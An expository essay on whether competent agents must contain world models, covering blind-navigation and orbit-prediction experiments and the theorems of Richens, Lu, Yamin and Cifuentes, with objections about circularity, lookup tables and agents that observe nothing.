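When the network was given only a short stretch of the past, its activations represented the forces, as in Newton's account of the planets. When it was given a long stretch, they represented the ellipse, as in Kepler's earlier account, and its predictions were more accurate. The task was the same in both cases, so task breadth can't explain the difference.

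Whether the original network had a weak model is also debatable. It predicted what would happen next extremely well, which is what a world model is for. But its training data contained no actions. If a passing object pushed a planet, Newton's law would still predict the planet's motion, but its old ellipse would not. A task that included such pushes would test for the law in a way that predicting undisturbed orbits does not.

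### Finding the way without sight

Many animals find their way around with poor information. Ants wander widely in search of food and then return by a nearly direct path. Biologists disagree about whether insects have maps, but an ant might get home using only a running total of how far it has gone in each direction, with no record of what it passed on the way.

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, gave artificial agents only this running total. The agents couldn't see, hear or feel collisions. They had to reach a given point in an unfamiliar simulated building, and were rewarded only for progress towards it. After training in 483 scanned scenes, they reached the goal 95% of the time in new ones, often by following walls. Agents without memory almost never succeeded.

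The running total doesn't include where the walls are, so the researchers tested whether the agent's memory held that information. After an agent finished a journey, they copied its memory into a second agent that had to make the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts, and its routes were 13 percentage points more efficient than those of agents that started with an empty memory. A separate network could also draw a rough floor plan from the memory. The plan overlapped with the true one by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent that had followed the same path. Some of the plan's detail came from the separate network's general knowledge of buildings, such as that walls often come in parallel pairs.

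These memories were selective. If an agent had gone down a dead end and come back, its positions during the detour were harder to recover afterwards. Wentworth's theorem would lead us to expect this from an agent that has limited storage and doesn't need the dead end again.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in a single building, with fixed coordinates. These agents learned nearly perfect shortest routes there and failed completely everywhere else. The researchers didn't test them for a map, but the agents' behaviour suggests that they had one in some form, so they aren't a clear case of a narrow agent without a model. A blind agent can't find short routes throughout a building unless its policy reflects where the walls are. An agent that stays in one building can learn this during training, whereas agents that face a new building each time have to gather the information on the way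 and keep it in memory.

Agents with better senses seemed to need maps less. When the researchers repeated the floor-plan test on agents with a depth camera, memories from trained agents scored slightly lower than memories from untrained ones on one measure (40.1% against 42.9%) and higher on another (61.8% against 53.1%). The sighted agents might have had maps that were harder to decode, or they might have stored less because they could look again, as Brooks's robots did.

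*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to varying the number of goals directly, by training a simulated robot called Ant on skill sets of different sizes. With too few skills, the robot visited less of its environment, and its learned features matched the true state less well. These two effects occurred together, so we can't tell whether the robot needed more skills or just more varied experience. The 20-state experiment by Richens and colleagues varied the amount of experience. None of these experiments changes only the number of goals and measures how much of the environment becomes decodable.

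### Which cases fit the breadth account

The fielder and the blind navigators fit the claim that an agent needs a model only of what its tasks depend on, and in both cases we could have worked out in advance what that was. The catching rule works in any wind, so a fielder can catch well without information about the wind. A blind agent in a strange building has to remember where it was blocked, or it will keep walking into the same walls. The contrast between the taxi networks also fits the claim, subject to the reservation about data.

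The networks trained on shortest routes and on orbits fit the premise only if we decide afterwards that their tasks were narrow. Most people would have called 21 million journeys or ten million solar systems broad before the networks were tested on detours or forces. We can explain any failure on a new test by saying that the training was too narrow in that respect, and no result could prove this explanation wrong. Working out beforehand what the training tasks depend on would be more informative. Finding shortest routes depends on the streets and their lengths, but hardly ever on knowing how to recover from a wrong turn.

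Several results suggest that task breadth isn't the only thing that determines how much of a world model an agent has. Allchin's successful agents had one task each, yet nearly always kept a readable record of the hidden state, and Bush and colleagues' network learned to plan from Sokoban alone. Letting the orbit networks see more of the past changed what probes could read from them, though the task stayed the same. Maps were harder to find in agents given a depth camera, even though those agents still had to work in many buildings.

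None of these systems is a counterexample to the theorems themselves. The taxi and orbit studies, for instance, examined activations, routes and further training, but did not measure failure rates on diagnostic goals.

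## Whether the breadth premise rescues the theorems or makes them empty

The breadth premise excludes thermostats as counterexamples to the theorems, but perhaps only by excluding every possible counterexample, so if no agent studied so far contradicts the theorems, the reason may be that none could. A critic can argue that the premise restates the conclusion, that no real agent satisfies it, that defenders can dismiss any apparent counterexample as too narrow, or that the "model" isn't anything inside the agent.

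### Goals that are questions in disguise

Making a robot choose between the goals "at most three openings in ten pushes" and "more than three" is close to asking it how often the door opens. Harwood and colleagues describe success at such goals as equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. Nayebi relates his bets to elicitation, the study of how to get people to reveal the probabilities they assign to events. On this view, the theorems show only that an agent has the answers to the questions it answers correctly about its environment.

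The breadth premise nearly makes one recent result empty. In their second theorem, Yamin and colleagues assume that an agent's memory is enough to estimate how valuable each action would be for a family of test goals. They conclude that the memory reveals the local transition probabilities. But they choose test goals whose values depend only on the next step. If the goal is to have the door open at the next step, the value of pushing is the chance that a push opens it, so a memory that gives the value already gives the probability.

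Richens and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which concerns only how often the agent succeeds. An agent could succeed without any part of it representing a probability. The proof has to show that the best chance of success depends only on the door, and then work out how far an imperfect agent's choices could mislead an observer. A theorem isn't empty just because its premises imply it, since that is true of every theorem with a valid proof.

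The premise can also be tested and found false independently of the conclusion, so it is not a mere rewording of it. Richens and colleagues raise a similar worry about interpretability experiments that edit a network's activations and look for a matching change in behaviour. They suggest that requiring such a change comes close to assuming a causal world model from the start. But an experiment can fail to find the change, as Allchin's did in two of five training runs, and an agent can likewise fail the arm-raising goals.

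The conclusion also covers tasks well outside the tests. Someone who recovers the transition probabilities from arm-raising choices can use them to plan any other task in the same house, such as carrying glasses upstairs. Lu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in such plans. Suppose a model's probability for any set of results of a single action is off by at most one percentage point. For a task of at most ten steps, its estimate of a plan's chance of success is then off by at most ten points. The plan that looks best in the model can be at most 20 points worse than the best plan in the real house.

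This guarantee weakens quickly when the model is less accurate. The arm-raising goals limit the error in each transition probability separately, and with 20 possible next states those errors can add up. If each probability is off by 0.01, the chance of landing in some set of those states can be off by 0.1, which makes the bound useless for a ten-step task.

The goals are still odd, but ordinary work sometimes involves the same kind of choice. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the repair takes three steps that each work 90% of the time, and any failure ruins the job, the repair succeeds 73% of the time. The robot should attempt it when the chance of finding an engineer is 60%, but look for an engineer when that chance is 80%. An observer who knows those two chances and sees the robot make these choices can conclude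 that the repair works between 60% and 80% of the time, although nobody designed the job to measure this.

The theorem's goals differ from the maintenance robot's job mainly in that they test every transition at finely spaced thresholds, while the job tests only a few transitions coarsely. So the charge of circularity fails against the theorem, but it does show that any quick application of the theorem leaves out a step. Applying it properly requires working out which transition probabilities an agent's actual tasks measure.

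### Agents that fail somewhere

Even if the premise isn't circular, it may not describe any agent that anyone will ever build. Lu and colleagues argue this by starting with a goal that an agent achieves less often than the best possible policy would. They then construct a longer goal that requires achieving the first one many times in a row, returning to the starting point each time.

Suppose a robot is 99% as successful as possible at one errand and plays every repetition the same way. After 11 repetitions its failure rate is above 10%, after 69 it is above 50%, and after 230 it is above 90%. In general, if the robot falls short by a fraction $\gamma$ on one errand, its success after $N$ repetitions is at most $(1-\gamma)^N$ of the best possible. Its failure rate will therefore exceed any limit below 100% if the goal is deep enough.

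Lu and colleagues summarise this as "general agents are not universal", but their proof covers only deterministic policies that respond to the current state and the goal, with no memory of earlier events. Such a policy can fail for a more basic reason, unrelated to the accumulation of small errors. Suppose the instruction is to push a shut door and later, from the same position, to pull it. A robot without memory does the same thing each time it is in that position, so it fails completely at a goal with two sub-goals.

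An agent with memory can, in principle, escape the repetition argument. A robot might be perfect at everything except one errand, at which it is 90% as successful as possible. It could treat a request to do that errand 20 times in a row as a new goal and do it perfectly. It would then be at least 90% as successful as possible at every goal, however deep. But this robot is contrived. A real one that drops a cup on one trip in a hundred will probably keep doing so, and the argument still gives a good reason to doubt that any real agent meets a strict limit at great depth.

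The theorem doesn't require the agent to succeed at everything. A robot that fails at 230 errands in a row may still choose correctly in every arm-raising goal about the bedroom door, and those goals are enough to work out how often that door opens. Lu and colleagues rely on this in their own method, where they certify one transition at a time and make no claim about the others.

Their test goals use exact numbers of openings. The robot must commit to one of two results:

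- *either* raise its left arm, then have the door open exactly $r$ times in $n$ pushes,
- *or* raise its right arm, then have it open exactly $r+1$ times in $n$ pushes.

Exactly $r$ openings and exactly $r+1$ openings in $n$ pushes are equally likely when the chance $p$ that a push works is $(r+1)/(n+1)$, so varying $r$ gives evenly spaced thresholds. If $p$ is 0.3 and there are ten pushes, the chance is 0.23 for exactly two openings, 0.27 for three and 0.20 for four. A perfect robot prefers three to two and three to four, so $p$ must be between 3/11 and 4/11. The method estimates $p$ as the midpoint, 0.32.

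An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late. If its failure rate on these goals is at most $\delta$, and $\delta$ is below one half, the error is at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

The first term comes from the spacing of the thresholds and shrinks as the number of pushes grows, but the second comes from the robot's mistakes and doesn't shrink. The table compares this bound with the original for a transition with a true probability of 0.3. The two bounds assume competence at slightly different goals.

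| Pushes | Highest failure rate | Bound from Lu and colleagues | Bound from Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 0.012 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.039 | 0.068 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.086 | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.027 | 0.015 |

The new bound is much tighter for an agent that is nearly perfect at goals of moderate depth. But for any failure rate above zero, the original bound becomes tighter once there are enough pushes. At a 20% failure rate, the original is tighter with 50 pushes, and at 10% it is tighter with 1,000.

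The evaluator certifies a transition if its true probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices, so the evaluator must already know that probability from a simulator, past records or direct measurement. This makes the method a way to audit the agent, but a poor way to learn about the environment. It also checks only the agent's first moves, so a robot that raised the correct arm and then abandoned the task would pass.

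Lu and colleagues tried the method on agents that had each learned from a random walk of 4,000 steps through an environment with 20 states and five actions. The share of transitions that passed was low, especially for strict standards:

| Allowed failure rate | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 15% | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

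The estimates for the transitions that passed were much more accurate than the rest, but the method almost guarantees this, since it discards transitions whose implied range misses the true value. A second experiment, in a maze with 625 positions, is more informative. The researchers put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent collected the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. Because this agent planned its routes with an explicit map it had learned, the result shows that certification can locate the reliable parts of a map, but not that other kinds of agent would have a map.

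Probably no real agent satisfies the premise if it must cover every deep goal in a complex environment. Many agents satisfy it if we apply it to one transition at a time, and the average-case results and Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem about partial models relax it in other ways. These weaker premises also support only part of the original conclusion, because an agent that satisfies them can still be badly wrong about whatever it hasn't mastered.

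### Relabelling the failures

Whenever an agent has a weak world model, defenders of the theorems can say that its tasks were too narrow. If "broad" just means "broad enough to produce a model", no agent could be a counterexample to the claim that broad competence requires a model.

The theorem is a mathematical result, so no robot can refute it. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, and a robot faces the counting goals with 50 pushes. The robot keeps choosing "more than $r$ openings" until $r$ reaches 20, as though the door opened 40% of the time. When $r$ is 19, that choice succeeds at most 8% of the time, while "19 or fewer openings" would succeed 92% of the time. The robot's failure rate on that goal is at least 90%, so it is not one of the competent agents that the theorem covers. A robot that chose accurately would have revealed the right probability.

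Experiments can test whether breadth explains why some trained agents have better world models than others. Experimenters need to fix the tasks, their weights and the standard of competence before looking at the agents, and to calculate what those tasks measure.

For example, suppose a robot has to carry glasses upstairs, either by the stairs or by a lift that sometimes jolts. A panel shows the chance that the lift will break the glasses on that trip, which may be 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. If the robot stumbles and breaks the glasses on 8% of trips by the stairs, it should take the lift when the panel shows 5% and the stairs otherwise. An observer who sees this pattern, and knows that the robot's failure rate on each errand is within 1 percentage point of the lowest possible, can conclude that the chance of stumbling is between 4% and 11%. That range follows from the tasks and the 1-point limit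 alone, so the researchers can publish it before they train anything.

The researchers could then train two groups of robots with the same kind of network on the same recorded trips through the house, including the stumbles. They would reward one group for carrying glasses safely and the other only for errands where a stumble does no harm. If breadth matters as its defenders suggest, the first group should end up with better information about the stairs. The researchers could compare the groups using probes, edits to the activations, or brief further training on a new task where stumbling matters.

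If the second group had equally accurate information about the stairs, breadth of reward would not have produced it. The experience itself, or the way the network learns, would be a better explanation. If robots in the first group carried glasses well but their choices implied a stumbling rate of 30%, the calculation would have to contain a mistake or a false assumption. Perhaps the stairs were safer on some days, and the robots could tell when.

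A defender could also leave the tasks alone and reinterpret the environment, saying that a robot that keeps breaking glasses has a good model of some other house. Lu and colleagues calculate the least that such a house must differ from the real one. Suppose the best policy achieves a goal of at most ten steps 80% of the time, and a robot achieves it less than 40% of the time. In any imaginary house where the robot's failure rate would be 10% or less, some action must have a set of outcomes whose probability differs from the real one by more than 1.6 percentage points. The imaginary model is therefore measurably wrong, and an observer who assumes without checking that an agent is competent may recover such a model instead of the true one.

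The objection is fair when someone decides that an agent's tasks were narrow only after finding that its model is weak, but not when they calculate the breadth of the tasks beforehand.

### A giant lookup table

Some critics accept that the tests are real and that an observer can recover probabilities from the agent's choices, but deny that the agent has a model. The usual example is a lookup table that lists an action for every goal. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* distinguishes agent behaviour (steering events towards particular results) from agent structure (being built a particular way inside). *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes the table as a standard example of a system that could have the behaviour without the structure.

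In a house with 20 states and five actions, a table of first moves for the counting goals with 50 pushes would have 100,000 rows, each containing "left" or "right". For a perfect agent, the 50 rows about any one transition begin with "right" and switch to "left" at some point. We can replace them with the number of the row where the switch occurs without losing any information. Dividing each of these numbers by 50 turns the table into a list of 2,000 estimated transition probabilities. So the table contains a world model by Richens and colleagues' definition, and extracting it takes little more than reformatting the table.

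The robot must also contain the information before it acts. It raises an arm before touching the door, so it can't get the answer by trying the door or looking at it again, as one of Brooks's robots might. If it reliably chooses well across many doors and thresholds, something already in it must depend on how those doors behave.

But this robot can't plan. Its table has no row for an instruction to carry glasses upstairs, and it has no way to work out a route from the 2,000 probabilities. An observer could extract them, calculate the best route and add a row. A robot with a planner could work out the route itself from the same information.

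A common reply is that real agents have too little memory to be lookup tables. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even the most efficiently encoded table grows with the number of entries and eventually becomes longer than a program that calculates the answers. This is convincing for an agent that must handle every goal in the theorem's class, since even the number of goals of depth two is too long to write out.

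Appealing to memory limits doesn't help much with the theorem's proof, however, because the proof needs so few goals. The table of first moves would fit in about 12 kilobytes, and each later move needs only a rule for getting back to the door, so an engineer could build this agent today. Memory limits may explain why widely competent agents plan, but that is a separate argument that the theorem doesn't support.

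Yamin and colleagues come closer to a result about the inside of an agent, because their theorem concerns what the agent must remember, such as which building a delivery robot is in. They don't assume that the agent calculates probabilities or has any particular design. They prove that its memory has to distinguish the environments, but acknowledge that they don't show how it does so.

The critics are right that the theorems don't show that an agent contains a simulator or a planner. But they would be wrong to conclude that the agent contains nothing, because the lookup table holds accurate information about 2,000 transitions.

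### A robot that observes nothing

Cifuentes extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see, including those where every state looks the same to it. He proves that even such an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities if its failure rate is low enough, which makes the word "model" look more doubtful.

Suppose someone gives the counting goal about the bedroom door to a robot whose cameras and microphones are all broken. The robot raises an arm and then moves at random. After enough wandering, it will have pushed the shut door ten times by chance. Each push works with probability $p$ whether or not the robot can tell that it was pushing a door, so it is as likely to succeed as a robot with perfect sight, even though it will never learn whether it succeeded.

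The random movement matters here. If two rooms look identical, but the way out is to the left in one and to the right in the other, a robot that always responds to the same view in the same way may never get out. A robot that chooses a direction at random will get out eventually. For this reason, Cifuentes first extends the theorem to policies that randomise and then to environments with hidden states.

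After the first move, the robot needs no information about the house, but to raise the better arm it must know roughly how often the door opens. Cifuentes explains that the result holds because the goals refer to the real states of the house, which the robot can't see. The theorem assumes that the robot chooses well but doesn't cover how it could have learned to. It couldn't have learned from its own observations, so the information must have come from its designers or from feedback about whether it had succeeded. Such feedback would itself be an observation of the house.

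The robot doesn't need a model if every state looks the same to it and we state its goals in terms of what it observes. Its record then consists of its own actions and one unchanging observation. The right actions are certain to achieve a goal about that record, unless the goal is impossible. The same policy is therefore best in every house, however the doors behave. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities an observer could recover when the robot can tell some states apart but not all, for example when it can hear the doors but not see them.

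Goals about hidden states can be legitimate. A doctor who sends patients home and never hears from them still needs to know which treatment works more often, because the patients' recovery matters whether or not the doctor sees it. The doctor can get that information from training or textbooks. The broken robot seems stranger because it has no such source and isn't penalized for wandering. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if goals rewarded speed, since moving at random would no longer be optimal.

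This case therefore limits what we can conclude from the theorem, but it doesn't prove that the theorem is empty. Whether an agent needs a model depends partly on whether we judge the agent by what happens or by what it can observe. Anyone who applies the theorem to an agent with limited senses has to say which standard they are using and why.

### What still follows about particular agents

The restricted theorems are not empty, because they support definite conclusions about agents that meet their conditions. They imply nothing about other agents, just as a theorem about numbers divisible by six implies nothing about seven.

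If an agent has a low failure rate on the diagnostic goals for some transition, an observer can recover the transition's probability from the agent's choices, within the stated error. This holds whether the agent is otherwise broad or narrow, and however it was trained. It doesn't follow that the agent plans, or that it would do well at other tasks that depend on the same probability.

Conversely, an agent whose policy doesn't reveal an accurate model must fail at least one goal in the class, and we can often say which. Suppose a robot's choices over 50 pushes imply that a door opens half the time, when it actually opens 30% of the time. When $r$ is 20, the robot chooses "more than 20 openings", which happens less than 5% of the time. Someone who knew about the error could predict this failure before giving the instruction. A failed probe wouldn't justify the same prediction, because the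 probe may have missed information that was there.

Richens and colleagues conclude from this reversed form that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They argue that if nobody can learn in advance how an environment works, no agent can have a guaranteed level of success at long tasks, and agents will have to do some learning as they act. This is right for tasks that depend on the unknown probabilities. But a robot that can complete a long list of errands by wandering doesn't need to know those probabilities to do so, however general it looks. The argument also doesn't rule out model-free training, since an agent trained that way can end up with a policy that encodes a model, as the experiments in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* suggest.

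We can't use the theorems to decide whether a narrow agent has a model. We have to look at what its task depends on, as with the delivery robot's sticky door and the thermostat's dial.

An agent that succeeds with a weak model is good evidence that its task doesn't require a stronger one. If a robot vacuum cleaner leaves every home clean and its policy contains no information about the furniture, then cleaning to that standard doesn't require such information, and no theorem can prove that it does. The robot's success is not evidence about whether harder tasks in the same homes require information about the furniture.
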